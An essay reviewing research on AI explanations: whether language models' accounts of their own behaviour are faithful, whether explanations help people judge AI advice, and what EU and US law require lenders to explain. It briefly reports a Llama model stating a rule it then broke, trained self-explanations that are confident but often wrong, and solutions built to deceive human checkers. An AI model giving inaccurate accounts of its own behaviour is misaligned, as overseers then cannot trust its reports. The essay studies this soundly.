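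*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines the general rules a model gives for its behavior, instead of its accounts of single answers. When asked how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, a Llama model wrote that it would not respond to them, but it then complied with one. The paper's method rewards the model when its stated rule agrees with what it does in a separate conversation. After the model was trained to correct its rules, the normalized simulatability gain rose from −9% to 81%.

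They can also reverse the training, changing the model's behavior to fit the rule it states. That would give the model something like the commitment that Peters thinks machine explanations lack. But a vague enough rule fits any behavior, and the models tended to drift toward principles like "be safe" until the researchers added safeguards. Pres and colleagues also expect the method to miss behavior that is too rare to come up in training.

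Explaining odd behavior is harder. After Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the findings of their own investigations, the larger Qwen model mentioned a decisive cue 61% of the time when the cue was the user's opinion and 70% of the time in the multiple-choice questions. But it also cited the cue about 30% of the time when it had made no difference. The smaller model cited the user's opinion in 84% of cases where it had mattered and 82% of cases where it hadn't, so it had mostly learned to cite the opinion regardless of its effect. On unexpected behavior, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

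The same researchers had more success training models to answer yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behavior. This skill carried over to kinds of prompts not in the training data. But when Qwen and Llama were trained on the same facts about Qwen, Qwen was no better than Llama at predicting whether an edit would change Qwen's behavior. Li and colleagues had found a large advantage for self-explanation with the same two models, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ.

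If another model can learn to explain Qwen equally well, people have less reason to give special weight to Qwen's own account. They can also test any account directly. Karvonen and colleagues' system runs 5 to 15 experiments in a full investigation, which costs a dollar or two. Dana's lender could start by deleting the clerk's note from her file and running the model again.

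## Do explanations help people judge correctly?

A correct account of why the lender's model refused Dana isn't enough for the staff to judge whether refusing her is a mistake. People who get advice from an AI system need to know when to follow it and when to overrule it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help with this by giving people the same advice with and without them and counting the correct decisions, and most of the results are disappointing.

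### Seeing how a simple model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. In the first, which had 1,250 participants, some people had a formula with two inputs, bathrooms and square footage, others had one with eight, and the rest had no formula. About half of the people with each formula could see its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while the other half saw only its price. The two formulas gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so any difference between the groups using them had to come from what people saw.

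For each apartment, participants guessed the formula's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input formula, and their own estimates were no better. On ordinary apartments, either formula helped a lot, and people would have done better still by copying its predictions. So helping people predict a model isn't the same as helping them decide. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) also makes this point.

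The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the weights could have noticed this from them, yet they corrected the price *less* than people who couldn't see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices closer to the American average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and the difference between the groups essentially disappeared.

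The researchers themselves saw from the weights that the formula overvalued bathrooms, so they invented the three-bathroom apartment. They say a hidden model would have been harder to debug. Reading a model can reveal its flaws to someone who is looking for them, as it did for the doctors who found the asthma rule, without helping someone who is using it to price apartments.

### Advice that comes with reasons

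Many early experiments found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the people. In one of them, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often, even a bad explanation, will make them more accurate.

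Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and they earned more for accuracy. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases chosen by LIME or an expert, and for logic questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

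On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words LIME picked to explain the recommended answer. In all three tasks, no kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing the confidence alone. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

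These two effects can cancel out in the average. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and an explanation raises people's accuracy by *g* on those cases and lowers it by *l* on the others, the overall change is

$$a\,g - (1-a)\,l$$

With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a one-point gain in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right offsets a loss of about five points on the cases it gets wrong. So people's average accuracy can stay the same while they get much worse at catching mistakes, which is often what they are there to do.

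The book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes in that task were on reviews that people found easy, so people may have noticed the errors and learned to rely on it less.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that such arguments made people rely on an AI's predictions more without significantly improving their accuracy. It also describes an earlier study in which Martens and colleagues had a language model turn SHAP credits into a story. General users found the story more convincing than the credits alone in 93% of cases. They also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but this didn't affect how often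 they agreed with it.

In 2026 the trade press reported an experiment in which explained advice did worse than unexplained advice. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is the primary paper. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for new ventures and projects. Some worked alone, some got an AI's recommendation, and some got the recommendation with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. People who also got reasons followed the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than those of people who got only the recommendation.

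Different versions of this study give different results on whether explained advice is better than no advice. In the 2025 paper, advice improved screening with or without an explanation. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which only the unexplained advice helped. In that version, the written explanations led evaluators to reject more of the proposals that an expert panel thought should advance. In both versions, explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the advice but did not improve their decisions. A decision counts as "correct" here if it agrees with the experts, who could also be wrong about which ideas will succeed.

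Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* discusses a similar trial that included doctors, which Xuhai Xu and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in August 2026. In it, 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians looked at photographs of skin conditions. They got an AI's prediction either alone or with similar images, a heat map of the important regions, or a language model's explanation in plain English, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

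DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that with the language model's explanations, lay people's accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, accuracy fell by only 14.6% when the AI was wrong. If these are percentage points, the formula above implies that explained advice helps lay people overall only when the AI is right more than about 61% of the time.

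Physicians improved by 17.7% with these explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did make physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Medical knowledge probably made the physicians harder to mislead, but their task was also different. They had to list the conditions that might explain what they saw, while lay people only had to say whether a mole was cancerous.

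*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system that explained its advice by pointing to features dermatologists already use. In a trial with 116 clinicians, the explanations raised their trust in the system and in their own diagnoses, but their diagnoses were no more accurate than with unexplained advice.

One reason may be that people read the explanation instead of studying the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing an AI's advice about a shift plan. They generally welcomed the explanations, which nevertheless drew their eyes away from the plan they were supposed to judge. They accepted about as much of the advice as before and were about as confident. Wright quotes Lane and colleagues, who similarly argue that the written reasons replace "independent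 verification".

### Getting people to think first

If explanations distract people from the case, having them study the case before they see any advice might help. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 new participants to price all 12 apartments before they knew there would be a formula. This time, people who could see the weights corrected the formula's mistakes about as well as those who couldn't. Thinking first may not be the only reason, because the screen also showed people their own first estimate instead of their guess at the formula's price.

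The early estimates also made it possible to measure how far people moved toward the advice. If someone's first estimate is $u_1$, the formula's price is $m$ and the final estimate is $u_2$, the weight of the advice is

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

A person who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-input formula, the hidden eight-input formula, and the hidden formula when the researchers called it a human expert.

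Designers use the term *cognitive forcing* for features that make people think about a case instead of just accepting advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites *To Trust or to Think* as finding that these features can reduce over-reliance, which means following an AI even when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes their drawbacks as slower decisions, more effort or less satisfied users.

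Another idea is to show people the case for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues tried this by highlighting both the positive and the negative words in a review. When the AI wasn't very confident, people agreed with it less often than when they saw only the words that supported its answer. But they didn't become more accurate overall, since people can doubt an answer without knowing which one is right.

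People may also prefer not to see an explanation. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants played loan officers reviewing real requests for $10,000. They could see why an AI rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They often chose not to, especially when their own bonus depended on repayment.

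### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with an AI's help did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

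Whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone did matter. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

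Results varied widely between the experiments behind this average, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) suggests one reason. It re-examined the 74 papers in this analysis and found that a typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether each decision was right. When people got explanations without feedback, the teams did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31 units. When they got both, the teams did better than that partner by 0.30.

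This result is promising, but the second figure comes from only 24 of the 370 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Even if feedback does make teams better, the explanations may not be the reason. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their teams beat both people and the AI working alone, but the teams did just as well with a confidence figure and no explanation.

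Short sessions also limit what we can learn from these experiments. Because researchers assign people to groups at random, the experiments are good evidence of how people react to explanations that are new to them. The people judging reviews for Bansal and colleagues spent 13 minutes on the whole task, on average. A loan officer who has worked with the same model for a year, and has seen which borrowers repaid, may use its explanations quite differently. Researchers also score people against known answers, so these experiments can't show whether an explanation helps someone notice that an accurate decision is unfair.

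### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations fail because they don't allow this. In their view, it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI reached the answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI says whether there is a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. With only a yes or no, she has to take the AI's word or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the route, she can follow the line with her finger and see whether it crosses a wall. (This works in one direction only, because a bad route doesn't prove that there is no good one.)

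When people can check answers perfectly, even a poor adviser is useful. Suppose the AI is right with probability *q* and a person working alone is right with probability *h*. If she accepts its correct answers and solves the rest herself, she will be right with probability

$$q + (1-q)\,h$$

In Fok and Weld's example, someone who is 80% accurate gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can check the AI's answers, her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, assuming the cases it gets wrong are no harder for her than the others. Without a way to check them, she would do best to ignore the AI.

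Most explanations in these experiments offer no such check. In another of their examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights an opening sentence saying the special effects "wowed" the reviewer. That sentence is positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, which the reader can learn only by reading the rest. By contrast, if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying he was born in Ulm is enough to confirm the answer.

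Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer:

| Could people verify the answer? | Results | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| No | 24 | No in 21; yes in 3, but the AI's answer and confidence alone were also enough |

This apparently perfect match depends on how Fok and Weld sorted the explanations, and they already knew the results when they did it. If people's success with an explanation influenced whether it counted as verifiable, the theory would fit almost any results. Some of their choices are debatable. They count written arguments for LSAT answers as impossible to verify but interactive arguments about other multiple-choice questions as verifiable, though a careful reader could presumably check some of each.

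The maze experiments are better evidence because the researchers varied how easy it was to check the AI's answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that people followed the AI's wrong answers less often when its mistakes were easier to see. In one version, the drawn route turned blue wherever it went through a wall. The groups shown the most obvious mistakes had only 15 or 16 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The human checkers in OpenAI's prover-verifier study also judged solutions more accurately as the solutions became easier to check, except when the solutions were meant to deceive them.

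The theory fits most of the other results too. Knowing that a formula adds $350,000 per bathroom doesn't tell anyone what an apartment is worth. A physician can compare a description of a skin lesion with the photograph and with what she knows about skin disease, while a layperson can only judge whether the description sounds right. But people don't need to verify each answer to work well with an AI. The people identifying birds with an AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, even though they saw only its answer and sometimes its accuracy on that kind of picture.

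If Fok and Weld are right, explanations are unlikely to help people judge predictions about loans and bail. No explanation lets anyone verify today that a defendant will commit a crime next year. Even if a rule list gives its complete reasons and a judge can follow every rule, she still can't tell whether the prediction will come true. She can check whether the defendant's age and record are correct, which is useful but falls well short of checking the prediction.

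### Simple models against explained complex ones

None of these experiments settles the dispute between Rudin and the defenders of after-the-fact explanation. Settling it would require an experiment in which one group makes decisions with a simple model and another uses an equally accurate complex model with an explanation added. In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared a formula that people could see with one they couldn't, but they gave nobody an after-the-fact explanation. Fok and Weld say that the choice between the two approaches has had no significant effect on decisions, but the apartment study is one of the two papers they cite for this.

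The closest comparison in their table is an image classification study by Kim and colleagues. It tested both after-the-fact saliency maps and explanations based on typical examples, like those Rudin's bird classifier gives. Neither kind helped people and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone. But a network that compares pictures with examples is still a large network, so the study didn't test a simple process.

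The FICO loan data would make a direct comparison fairly easy, since a short decision tree predicts defaults about as well as a large set of boosted trees. Researchers could put errors into some of the files, give some loan officers the tree and others the boosted trees with SHAP credits, and count the errors each group caught.

Even then, the experiment would test only part of Rudin's argument. She expects much of the benefit to come before anyone uses the model, when experts read and repair it. To test this, researchers could give doctors a month with either the additive pneumonia model or a neural network and its explanations, and see which group finds the asthma mistake.

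## What a person affected by a decision needs to be told

Loan officers and doctors can often decide whether to follow a model, but Dana can't, because the lender chose the model and used it on her. She wants either to show that the refusal was wrong or to get a different answer next time.

### The rule, its justification and a way to change the result

Dana could ask the lender which rule it actually applied, how it justifies that rule, and what change would get her the loan.

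The Florida rule list predicts another arrest for every man aged 18 to 20. A 20-year-old man with a clean record can read the rule and see that nothing he does will change the prediction until he turns 21. But he can't learn from it why a court should hold his age and sex against him. He also needs evidence of how well the rule predicts and an argument that using it is fair.

A simple process can give people the rule, and they can work out from it which changes, if any, would help. An explanation added to an opaque model usually gives only part of the rule, or an approximation. It is best at showing which changes would help, because the lender can run the model on an altered application and truthfully report the result. Neither approach supplies the justification, since knowing that a late payment added 40 points to Dana's score doesn't show that it should have.

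Some legal scholars think a person affected by a decision most needs to be told the justification for it. They hold that European data protection law is meant to let people challenge the grounds of a decision, which takes more than a description of how a computer reached it (cited in Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*).

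### What European law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It argued that trade secrecy protected everything else.

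The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to their data. A company must provide this even if its system is complicated. It can't just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, since most people wouldn't understand either.

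An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give the woman much more, including the formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check hers against them. The Court of Justice didn't require that much. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must show it to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

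A short rule list or point score should meet this standard fairly easily if people can understand its inputs. A surrogate model may not meet the "actually applied" requirement. The clinic that blamed a man's blood pressure would fail the standard, however clear its letter was, because its network never received that measurement.

Counterfactuals are more likely to be enough. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the woman the extent to which different data would have changed the result. That would allow opaque models if their counterfactuals are true, but the suggestion concerned this kind of credit profile, and counterfactuals may not always be enough.

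Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask an organization for a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision it made using certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes.

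The Act's general date of application is still August 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide to the recent amendments by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and govern high-risk systems of this kind until December 2, 2027. It didn't postpone Article 86 by name, but the article depends on that classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before then. Even after that date, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use only if their designs change significantly. Systems for public authorities are an exception and have until August 2030 to comply. A private lender that keeps its old model might therefore not have to explain its decision to Dana under Article 86, though the GDPR would still apply.

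American credit law has traditionally required a narrower explanation. In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to entitle rejected applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal. The official commentary on the rules has let lenders name a factor, such as length of residence, without describing how or why it counted against the applicant. Dana might get a letter listing "late payment" and "high debt" without learning that fixing either one would have been enough. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who is told only "insufficient credit history". She can't verify that the assessment is accurate or find out whether the lender treated similar people the same way.

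### When the lender chooses the explanation

Developers debugging their own model want the most accurate explanation they can get. Bordt and colleagues call this a *cooperative* context. A loan refusal is *adversarial* because the lender knows that Dana might use its explanation against it, so it has a reason to prefer one she can't challenge.

The lender doesn't have to lie to get one. It can choose the explanation method, the method's settings and the group of people it compares her with. It can even choose among equally accurate models that produce different explanations. Bordt and colleagues tried this on several standard datasets:

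- In German credit records with 20 features per person, a common type of opaque model allowed more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.
- On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions. Their SHAP explanations could still differ considerably for a patient on whom they agreed.
- On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

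Suppose the high debt in Dana's file belongs to another customer with the same name. If the lender's letter mentions the debt, she will spot the mistake. If it mentions only her late payment, the letter is accurate, but she has no reason to ask about the debt.

People have some protection against this when they deal with the same expert for years, because an expert who gives false reasons risks losing their trust. Bordt and colleagues point out that a single exchange lacks this incentive, and Dana may apply to this lender only once.

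They conclude that outside examiners should ignore the lender's explanations and test the model themselves. An examiner must be able to submit cases and see the results even to check whether an explanation has anything to do with the model. With that access, she can look directly for discrimination using cases she picks. This is good advice for a regulator, but Dana has one application and no staff, so the lender still has to tell her something.

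Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposing interests. One reason for doubt is that a lender could search through many equally accurate simple models for one whose rules sound innocent. But it would then have to make its decisions by those rules, whereas a lender with an opaque model can choose a more innocent-sounding explanation without changing any decisions.

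### What it takes to overturn a decision

Contesting a loan refusal is different from *recourse*, which means changing one's circumstances to get a better result. According to Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, people who seek recourse accept that the lender judged them correctly, while people who contest a refusal think they would have repaid the loan.

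One of their examples seems to give an applicant strong grounds to contest a refusal. They trained a large decision tree on German credit records, and it refused someone who had asked for a loan of 1,344. It would have approved him if he had asked for 38 more and nothing else had changed. That is absurd, since a bigger loan is normally harder to repay.

But it doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The mistake could be the approval at 1,382. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors all have this weakness. Even when an explanation conflicts with a correct intuition about lending, the conflict only shows that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case. Most models do, so a lender could admit the error and stand by its decision. (The example is a better argument for replacing the model. The large tree was right 68% of the time, while a tree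 that asked at most three questions about each applicant was right 73% of the time.)

They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among models that the lender has equally good reason to use. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 of them approve Dana while 70 refuse her. Either approval or refusal is the right decision given her file, so at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. In general, if a share q of the models approve her, then for a model picked at random

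$$P(\text{wrong about Dana}) \ge \min(q,\, 1-q)$$

"Right" here means the decision the lender would make if it knew the true chance of repayment for people with her recorded features. If refusing her was right, the 30 models that approve her are wrong, and the lender's model isn't among them. The 30 to 70 split shows that her result depended partly on which model the lender happened to pick, not that there is a 30% chance her refusal was a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) similarly observes that a model's uncertainty about a case isn't really an explanation but can help someone argue for a reversal.

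The second kind of evidence is a mistake in the data, which is much easier to argue about. If Dana can prove that the debt isn't hers, and the model approves her without it, the lender can't keep refusing her unless it doubts its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see her file and the model's result with the corrected figure. The Court of Justice treats the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation, and Dana would have both.

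The third is evidence that the model never considered. If a program accuses a student of cheating, she can show her professor earlier drafts of the essay. Dana might have a signed contract for a better job. In theory, using relevant extra evidence well can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions. But the lender has no model that takes such a contract into account, so Dana has to convince someone with the authority to approve her that it matters. If a loan officer made the original decision with the model's advice, Dana also needs to know how much weight the officer gave that advice.

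Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. Their reading goes further than the Court's judgment, which doesn't mention how other equally good models would have decided. They acknowledge that their proposals could be expensive for lenders and might expose proprietary information. They also assume that both sides want the decision to be accurate, and leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

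A person can also object to a rule's justification rather than its accuracy. The 20-year-old defendant might accept that the rule predicts arrests correctly and still object to a court using his sex. None of this evidence would help him with that objection.

### Counterfactuals as advice

Many people who are refused a loan care more about getting one than about proving the decision wrong. Wachter and her colleagues proposed counterfactuals partly for this reason. A lender can tell Dana that it would have approved her if her debt had been low. It doesn't have to publish its model to tell her this, and she doesn't need to understand the model to act on it. A regulator can check the statement by running her application again with the debt lowered. Each answer reveals a little about the model, and someone who collected enough answers could reconstruct much of it, but one or two per applicant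 reveal very little.

Advice based on a counterfactual applies only to the change it describes, since Günther and colleagues showed that a counterfactual may reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other cases. Even making that change can fail to produce the promised result, for several reasons.

The lender may have a different model by the time Dana comes back. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical person in the German credit data using boosted trees, then tried them on a logistic regression that had made the same original decision. Fewer than half still worked. On the breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest had none. (Replacing one kind of model with another is a bigger change than a routine update, so fewer counterfactuals might fail after an update.)

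If Dana pays off the debt with her savings, a model that also considers savings might refuse her again. The lender's statement was true, but it assumed that nothing else in her file would change.

A change can also improve an applicant's score without making repayment more likely. The man who asked for 1,344 could ask for 1,382 and get his loan, but he'd be no better able to repay it. If many applicants did this, the lender would probably notice the losses and fix the model, and the advice would stop working. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore think good recourse should change both the decision and the person's prospects of repaying, which paying down debt may well do.

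A lender could make its advice more dependable by promising to honor it. Dana's letter might read, "If you pay off this debt by June 30 and nothing else in your file gets worse, we will approve the same loan." This would make the explanation a commitment, which Peters found missing from machine explanations. The lender would then bear the risk of changing its model before June 30, which seems fair because Dana has no say in when it does so.
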